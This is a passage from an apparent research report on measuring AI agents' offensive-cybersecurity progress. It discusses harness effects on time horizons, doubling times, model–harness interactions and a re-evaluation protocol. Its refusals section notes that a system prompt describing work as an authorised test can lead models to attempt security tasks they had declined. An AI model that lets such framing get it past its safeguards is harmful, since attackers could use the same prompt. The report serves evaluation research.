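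A trend that already includes harness improvements, as METR's may, causes a different error: it understates the harness gain in months of model progress. Suppose that better models alone would double the horizon every 6 months, and that better harnesses shorten this to 4.2 months. A new harness that doubles an old model's horizon would then count as 4.2 months of progress, although better models alone would have taken 6 months to produce the same gain. AISI's trend mostly avoids this problem because it uses a simple harness and a fixed budget.

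### The latest doubling times

The table converts the same sixfold gain into months using each of the main estimates. The last row repeats the illustration above and is not a published figure.

| Trend | Doubling time | Sixfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Lyptus Research, security, models since 2019** | 9.8 months | 25 months |
| **AISI, security, estimate of November 2025** | 8 months | 21 months |
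| **Lyptus Research, security, models since 2024** | 5.7 months | 15 months |
| **AISI, security, estimate of February 2026** | 4.7 months | 12 months |
| **METR's data, software, models since late 2024** | 4.2 months | 11 months |
| **AISI's 4.7 months with a 60% steeper trend** | 2.9 months | 7.6 months |

AISI calculated the 4.2 months from METR's results. In its own estimate, leaving out any one model gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the sixfold gain would equal 11 to 13 months of model progress. The period covered and the token budget evidently affect the doubling time much more than any single model does.

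An earlier study of security tasks, Peters's *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, found a similar doubling time of about 5 months in mid-2025. The best models then had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes. The study, which was the forerunner of the Lyptus study, gave each model one attempt per task and allowed 25 tool calls on one of the harder benchmarks. Peters listed testing richer harnesses such as Claude Code as a stretch goal for the follow-up, to see how much the horizon would move with better tools.

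Progress since February 2026 has probably been faster than most of the table implies. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, were well above AISI's trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Including Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time in METR's data from 4.2 months to 4.0. In December, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, described a further advance.

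The pace could also drop again. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a commentary whose title implies a doubling every 3.6 months, predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. The same harness gain equals more months of model progress when models improve more slowly.

The number of months implied by the trend can differ a lot from the actual time between two releases. METR put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, and *I underestimated AI capabilities again* cites an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. That is 1.2 doublings, or about 5 months of progress at 4.2 months per doubling, but the models came out 2.5 months apart. The post doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the test has few very long tasks and many of their human times are guesses.

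### Horizons longer than the longest task

Lyptus Research's 10.5-hour horizon has the same weakness. The longest task in the study took people about 6.8 hours, according to the same short summary, so the horizon depends on extending the fitted curve beyond the data. A rise from 3.1 to 6.8 hours would equal 6.5 months of model progress. The other 3.5 months of the gain come from extending the curve.

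AISI's sixfold gain is safer because both horizons lie within the range of its task lengths. Its newest results fall outside that range. GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six tasks longer than eight hours, and on the sixth as well once AISI removed the token cap. Because there are almost no failures to fit, the tests can't show how much a better harness would add to such a model. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that its original tasks also mostly took people eight hours or less.

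Errors in the human times can change the horizons without changing the number of months. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) shows that the horizon changes with the share of human teams that count as experts. But if slower experts took twice as long on every task, both horizons would double, so their ratio and the number of months would stay the same.

Uneven errors don't cancel in this way. The 2025 study estimated that InterCode-CTF tasks take a human between 10 seconds and 10 minutes, while the summary of the Lyptus study gives 4.5 to 41 minutes. The shortest time grew 27-fold and the longest about fourfold. Revisions like these stretch some parts of the scale more than others, so the same improvement in an agent could count as a different number of doublings.

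### Why 50% and 80% horizons can disagree

The success rate chosen for the horizon can also change the result. On the logistic curve that METR fits, with steepness *β*,

80% horizon = 50% horizon × 4^(−1/*β*).

The 50% and 80% horizons give the same number of months only if the new harness leaves *β* unchanged, so that both grow by the same factor. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 2 hours and *β* = 1, which puts its 80% horizon at 30 minutes. A harness that prevents careless failures on short tasks might raise *β* to 2 and leave the 50% horizon where it was. The 80% horizon would then double to an hour, a gain of 4.7 months, while the 50% horizon would show no gain.

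Some harness changes may well work like this. The extra roles that Bouchari and colleagues added to their agent raised its success rate per run but not the number of tasks it could solve in three tries. METR finds very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons, and AISI's 8-month estimate applied to both. That supports using the same doubling time for both thresholds, but it doesn't mean a particular harness raises both horizons equally.

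### Using falling prices

A harness can also make the same result cheaper. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared agents on a public leaderboard that records both accuracy and cost, and found that in the strongest cases a different harness reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. In their estimate, progress in AI typically cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so a 100-fold saving equals roughly two years of model progress. In general,

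months = 12 × log(old cost / new cost) / log(yearly price fall).

The result depends heavily on how fast prices fall. If they fell fivefold a year, the same saving would equal almost three years of price declines. The leaderboard's benchmarks cover software, science, web browsing and customer service, but not security. The 7.7-fold saving in tokens from AISI's redesigned harness would equal about 11 months of price declines at a tenfold yearly fall, if cost is proportional to tokens.

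The price method assumes that prices fall tenfold each year. AISI's open-weight comparison can be used to check this assumption, because it includes prices for models with similar scores and known release dates. The first two rows below give the average cost per task on tasks that both models solved every time. The third row gives the cost of a 100-million-token run on a cyber range.

| Earlier and later model | Cost | Months by price | Months between releases |
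|---|---|---|---|
| **Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2** | $15.17 and $6.12 | 5 | 4 |
| **Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro** | $12.50 and $0.28 | 20 | 5 |
| **Opus 4.5 and GLM-5.2** | $85 and $46 | 3 | Just under 7 |

The method works well for the first pair but gives four times the true gap for the second. List prices reflect profit margins and competition as well as a model's efficiency, and each pair compares prices from two different companies. AISI also ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

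A gain measured in months of falling prices is also different from one measured in months of growing ability. The coding harnesses that Golev compared differed by at most 8 points in success rate but by up to a factor of 40 in tokens per solved task. If cost were proportional to token use, switching from the least to the most token-efficient harness would equal 19 months of falling prices, even if the model solved hardly any more tasks.

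## Whether model and harness effects can be separated

The conversions into compute and months use a harness gain measured on one model. If a harness adds about the same to every model, an evaluator can apply that gain to models nobody has retested, including ones that are no longer available. If the gain varies a lot between models, the evaluator has to run an old model in the new harness to learn its score. The studies that test the most combinations of models and harnesses cover coding, scientific computing and general assistant tasks, so their results apply to security only indirectly.

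### Evidence that the effects add up

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, treat an agent like a student sitting an exam. They use item response theory, the statistics behind tests such as the SAT, which gives each test taker an ability and each question a difficulty. They then split the agent's ability in two:

log-odds of success = model's ability + harness's ability − task's difficulty.

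Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. A harness that adds 1 to the log-odds raises a 50% success rate to 73%, but a 90% rate only to 96%. Two models can therefore gain different numbers of percentage points from a harness even when model and harness do not interact on the log-odds scale.

With this formula, Ge and colleagues could predict which coding tasks an agent would solve, even if its model and harness had never appeared together in the data. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) extended the formula with a term for each pair of model and harness, to test whether the two abilities simply add. The data came from two public leaderboards, SWE-bench Verified (500 software repairs) and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 command-line tasks). The table shows how much of the variation in ability each term accounts for. "Crossed runs" are those left after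 removing every model that appears in only one harness and every harness that appears with only one model.

| Data | Runs | Model | Harness | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SWE-bench Verified, all runs** | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| **SWE-bench Verified, crossed runs** | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| **Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs** | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| **Terminal-Bench 2.0, crossed runs** | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

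The first row is the least reliable. On SWE-bench Verified, 93 of the 111 models appear in only one harness, so the data can't separate the model's effect from the harness's. Even in the crossed runs, the harness's share could plausibly range from 2% to 39%.

Bulut also predicted the scores of runs left out of the analysis. When the model and the harness had each appeared in other runs, the average error on Terminal-Bench was 4.1 points. On SWE-bench, it was 7.4 points for pairs whose model and harness had each appeared, but never together. Averaging the same model's other runs did about as well, with errors of 4.9 and 7.2 points. On these leaderboards, knowing the harness improves the prediction little once the model is known.

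An experiment on machine learning tasks suggests the same. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared four elaborate harnesses with a single session of a plain coding agent, using the same models, hardware and time limit. The plain agent matched or beat the others with every strong model. With the weaker Gemma 4 31B, one elaborate harness had a higher average, but the difference was within the margin of error. The paper also cites a study of 35 releases of software-engineering harnesses that found no significant improvement when the model was held fixed.

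Credit is easy to divide between model and harness when replacing the harness adds almost nothing. But Brilliantov and colleagues also found that a model performed much better when it could explore files and run code itself than when it could only write text in a chat interface. The evidence for small harness effects therefore applies to switching between capable agent harnesses, not to moving from a bare prompt to an agent.

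### The same leaderboard, with large interactions

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, analysed many of the same SWE-bench submissions and stressed the differences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks depending on the harness, a range of almost 30 percentage points. In nine cases, the leaderboard had results for two models in the same two harnesses, and in six of these the interaction between model and harness was statistically significant. An agent from the company EPAM did better than the Agentless harness with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but worse with GPT-4o, an interaction of 15 percentage points.

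These findings are compatible with Bulut's small pair term. The submissions range from almost no tasks solved to 79%, so models differ widely, and a pair term that accounts for 5% of the total variation can still be large. In the crossed SWE-bench runs, the pair term has a standard deviation of about 0.56 in log-odds, enough to move a 50% success rate to 64%. An additive formula can therefore fit a whole leaderboard well and still be more than 10 points off for a particular old model.

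Some of the apparent interaction is noise or poor labelling. Three submissions that paired EPAM's agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, probably in part because the harness changed between submissions. Bulut also found two submissions with broken result files, one of which marked every task as failed. Including them would have made the variance of the pair term more than five times as large.

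Terminal-Bench is the closest of these tests to security work, since its agents use a command line and some tasks involve breaking codes. But its results are weak evidence about finding and exploiting software flaws, where a debugger or ready-made exploit may matter much more than any tool does in routine programming.

### A regression in which harnesses matter more than models

Gundlach and colleagues reach the opposite ranking from Bulut. They used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models in several harnesses, and included 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. The benchmarks they list cover programming (SWE-bench Verified Mini and USACO), scientific work (CORE-Bench Hard, SciCode and ScienceAgentBench), general assistant questions (GAIA), web browsing (Online Mind2Web) and customer service (TAU-bench Airline). Most benchmarks had one general-purpose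 harness and one built for that benchmark.

Gundlach and colleagues first regressed the log-odds of accuracy on the benchmark and the logarithm of cost, which together explained about 52% of the variation. They then added either a term for each model or a term for each harness, and the harness terms improved the fit more. The result was similar when they added both, in either order.

Two features of this method probably make the harness look more important relative to the model. Stronger models often cost more, and because the regression accounts for cost first, it may attribute some of their advantage to cost rather than to the model. Each model also has a single term for all benchmarks, while most harness terms apply to only one. A single term fits poorly for a model that is good at programming and poor at browsing, but the term for a harness used only for browsing has to fit only browsing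 results. The regression therefore measures accuracy relative to cost on a mixed set of tasks, while Bulut's analysis concerns ability on one benchmark at a time.

Some models got worse in a specialised harness, which is stronger evidence that model and harness effects can't be cleanly separated. On GAIA, two models kept the same order in both harnesses only 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no relation. The table shows four examples from the leaderboard's pages *GAIA Benchmark* and *HF Open Deep Research*.

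| Model | General-purpose harness | Open Deep Research | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning** | 64.2% | 35.8% | −28 points |
| **o4-mini, low reasoning** | 58.2% | 47.9% | −10 points |
| **o4-mini, high reasoning** | 54.5% | 55.8% | +1 point |
| **Claude Opus 4** | 30.3% | 57.6% | +27 points |

Each score comes from a single run over 165 questions. The last row looks doubtful because Opus 4 scored 64.8% in the general-purpose harness at a higher reasoning setting. A 34-point difference between settings could mean that something went wrong in the lower-scoring run. If so, part of the 27-point gain comes from an error in the baseline.

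None of the benchmarks tests hacking, so the regression can't show whether models or harnesses explain more of the variation in security scores. The reversals show that a harness built for a task can lower a model's score on it, as CAI and GCAI seemed to do in Alias Robotics' tests.

### A preregistered experiment on GAIA

On leaderboards, whoever submits a result chooses the model and harness. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) instead tested every model in every harness, with hypotheses registered in advance. Five models attempted 139 questions three times each in three harnesses. The first harness was ReAct, the second had a planner, an actor and a rater that could send the work back, and the third had a planner that wrote a plan for a separate executor. The table gives the share of correct answers on the 86 harder questions.

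| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 31% | 51% | 24% | 26 points |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 points |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 points |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview** | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 points |
| **GPT-5.5** | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 points |

These figures leave out attempts that a software fault in Anthropic's service cut short. If those attempts count as wrong answers, the gap for Opus falls from 28 points to 14.

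Starace expected the harness to matter less for more capable models. That held for the Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap between harnesses fell from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus, but on the harder questions Opus had the largest gap. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the harnesses had the same effect on every model.

The 28-point figure may reflect differences in tools as well as loop design. ReAct had a web browser instead of the search tool the other two harnesses had, and it lacked their text editor. The other two had identical tools, so comparing them better isolates loop design. Moving from the rater design to the executor design lowered Haiku's score by 26 points and raised Gemini's by 11, an interaction of 37 points. The effect on Gemini therefore would not have predicted even the direction of the effect on Haiku.

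GAIA questions mostly require searching, reading files and reasoning, so the best harness for GAIA may not be the best for security tasks. But security evaluators still can't assume that a better model depends less on its harness, particularly on hard tasks.

### The CORE-Bench case study

In CORE-Bench, an agent must rerun the code behind a published scientific paper and report a result. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in several harnesses on a corrected, 39-task version of the benchmark.

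| Model | CORE-Agent | Vendor's own harness | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4** | 51.3% | 94.9% (Codex) | 84.6% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 82.1% | 89.7% (Claude Code) | 82.1% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 100% | 92.3% (Claude Code) | 82.1% |

GPT-5.4 scored 44 points higher in its vendor's harness than in CORE-Agent, while Opus 4.6 scored 8 points lower. The Opus 4.6 drop is only three tasks, and its two runs used different reasoning settings. GPT-5.4 used the same setting in both harnesses, so its gain is much more convincing.

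Equal scores could also reflect different abilities. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that model and harness effects "are not cleanly separable", because the harness limits which approaches the model can take and the model determines how well it uses them. GPT-5.4, for instance, read answers off images of charts in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs but only 1% of its Codex runs. Agents that fell back on a chart after failing to run the code often got the answer wrong.

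Some of the failures come from a harness defect that left certain CORE-Agent runs with broken links to the data folder. In one of these runs, GPT-5.4 looked up the paper's results online and submitted the wrong figure. Opus 4.6 met a similar fault on the same task, repaired the links and solved the task. This difference is a real interaction between model and harness, but fixing the harness would probably shrink it.

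This work resembles security testing more than GAIA does, because security testing also involves getting unfamiliar software to run and working out why it fails. Project Naptime remains the better evidence on whether an agent can discover a vulnerability, which this work doesn't test. Naptime's 66-point interaction on buffer overflows was larger than any in these studies.

Adding a model effect and a harness effect works fairly well for estimating averages over many models, but the evidence favours running the test to find out how one old model performs in one new harness.

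### Old models in harnesses built for newer ones

A new run can be biased too. Anything that lowers the old model's score in the new harness makes the harness look less useful and later models look like a bigger advance.

The most basic obstacle is that the original version of a model may no longer be available. Developers withdraw old models, and some update a model without changing its name. If an evaluator compares a published score with a new run of an improved version, the comparison will overstate the gain from the new harness. Rerunning the model in the old harness reveals such a change, because an unchanged model should reproduce the published score. Starace used fixed versions where providers offered them, but Google's preview model had none. Open-weight models avoid this problem.

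A short context window puts an older model at a disadvantage, because a newer harness may use long instructions and keep a long history, leaving little room for the task. In Starace's experiment, 33 attempts ended because the prompt had become too long, and 27 of them came from Haiku in the rater design. An evaluator can count such endings and repeat the affected runs with context compaction. An evaluator can also cap the newer model's window at the older one's size. If the newer model then loses most of its lead, context length explains more of the gap than reasoning does. Brilliantov and colleagues ran a similar test on their plain agent.

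Unfamiliar tool formats have the same effect, sometimes to a much greater degree. On the leaderboard page *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, o3 solved 46% of the 50 tasks in one run and none in another. The zero more likely reflects a poor fit with the harness than a lack of programming skill. Counting malformed tool calls would help confirm this, as would using a simple adapter to give the old model the same tools in a format it knows.

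**Tuning to newer models** is harder to detect because it causes no visible failures. Developers adjust prompts and stopping rules until the models they use do well, and an older model may need different ones. This bias, which METR raised as a concern about its own GPT-3.5 Turbo results, lowers the old model's score in the new harness. Similarly, an old harness that suits only the old model lowers the newer model's score. Spending equal effort on prompts for each model would show how much of the gap between their scores closes.

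A newer model trained inside a harness could have an advantage that no prompt can give an older model. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code while adapting Claude Code to Claude. On the leaderboard page *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)*, the model scores 62.2% on CORE-Bench Hard in Claude Code and 37.8% in CORE-Agent, which fits that idea. But the same gap would appear if Claude Code were a better harness for models in general, and Opus 4.6 later scored higher in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code on the corrected tasks. METR's tests also found no clear advantage for vendors' harnesses.

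If such training does help, it inflates the new model's score in the new harness, and the harness gain measured on that model won't carry over to older models. One check is to run every model in a neutral harness, as SWE-bench does with mini-SWE-agent, a plain loop with only a command line. Another is to rename and reorder the tools in the vendor's harness, which should lower scores more for models that rely on habits from training than for models that follow the instructions.

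### Refusals

A model that declines a security task scores zero, the same as one that tries and fails. If a newer model has stricter safeguards, its score will understate its ability, and progress between models will look too slow. The harness can also raise a model's score without changing its skill, because a system prompt that describes the work as an authorised test may lead the model to attempt tasks it had previously declined. That increase still matters when assessing misuse, because an attacker could write the same prompt.

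Provider filters can stop a run even when the model does not refuse. Starace recorded 28 blocked attempts on GAIA, all on two questions. Security tasks require attacks by design, so filters will probably interfere far more often.

Evaluators should label refusals and blocked runs separately and publish scores with and without them. If they drop the affected tasks for one model, they should drop them for every model, because the tasks that trigger refusals may also be the hardest, and removing them for one model alone would bias the comparison. Where a developer grants access to a version trained without refusals, running it would show how much ability the safeguards hide.

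### Familiar tasks and overfitted harnesses

Newer models may have seen published solutions to a test during training, which would raise their scores in every harness and overstate how much the models have improved. If the new harness also makes a remembered solution easier to carry out, this exposure inflates the harness gain and the interaction between model and harness too. Palisade Research's check for flags that an agent never found catches only the most obvious cases.

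Liu and colleagues looked for signs of training-data contamination on SWE-bench by checking whether the best agents did better on older tasks, and found no detectable effect of age. This is weak reassurance for comparisons across model generations, because if all the tasks predate the models' training data, the models may have seen old and recent tasks alike. A stronger control is to compare the newer models' lead on the old tasks with their lead on tasks written after the newest model's training ended.

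A harness can also fit a test too closely. Nadgir and colleagues describe how this usually happens. Developers watch an agent fail, then adjust its prompts, time limits or recovery steps to suit that benchmark. This inflates the measured gain from the harness, especially for the model used during tuning. Testing on a separate set of tasks exposes much of this overfitting, and testing on tasks from a different field exposes more. When Nadgir and colleagues moved to papers from mostly new fields, GPT-5.4 in Codex scored 89.5%, down from 94.9% at the same setting on the earlier papers. The new set had only 19 tasks, so this small drop could easily be chance, but a large drop would have been a warning of overfitting.

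### A protocol for re-evaluating old models

These controls fit into one procedure for a security benchmark:

1. **Run all four cells again.** Test the old and new models in the old and new harnesses during the same period, with fixed versions. If the old model is no longer available, mark its missing score as an estimate and include the uncertainty from the pair term.
2. **Use several harnesses per model.** At least one should be a plain harness that no developer is known to have trained on, and one should suit the old model's context window and tool format. Bulut recommends running every new model in a fixed reference harness and a few strong models in every new harness, which builds up crossed data over time.
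3. **Give each model equal tuning effort.** Set the same number of hours and trial runs, and use development tasks that don't count towards the final score. Choose each model's best harness on those tasks as well, because choosing after the final test rewards lucky runs.
4. **Match the budgets.** Report success at several token limits, along with cost and time, since harnesses can differ as widely in token use as those that Vats and Golev compared.
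5. **Use tasks newer than every model's training data.** Keep them private until testing ends. Read the logs for errors and shortcuts too, since Nadgir and colleagues found 15 faulty tasks and 20 with shortcuts in the original CORE-Bench Hard.
6. **Repeat every run.** Count refusals, crashes, overflows and malformed tool calls separately from honest failures.
7. **Report the interaction with its uncertainty.** Give all four scores, and state the interaction in both percentage points and log-odds.

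Estimating the interaction between model and harness takes more tasks than most security benchmarks have. The interaction combines four scores, one for each pairing of two models with two harnesses, so its error is larger than that of any one score. With *n* tasks, one run per task and success rates near 50%, treating the four scores as independent gives a standard error of about 1/√*n*. For Cybench's 40 tasks, that is about 16 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 31 points. A margin of 10 points would take almost 400 tasks. Using the same tasks for every model-harness pair usually narrows the margin. Repeated runs also help, but they can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having few tasks.

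The main objection to such a large design is cost. Ge and colleagues report that a full run on SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average, and a study with four models and four harnesses would need 16 full runs before any repeats. Bulut offers a cheaper first pass, in which a program picks each task to match the agent's estimated ability. With 25 tasks, the estimate was within 3.2 points of the full score on average.

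A short adaptive test assumes that tasks keep the same order of difficulty for every agent. A new debugger could break that assumption by making one group of security tasks much easier without changing the rest. The test can still help an evaluator choose which old models to run on the full set of tasks, but it could miss the interactions between model and harness that the full run is meant to find.
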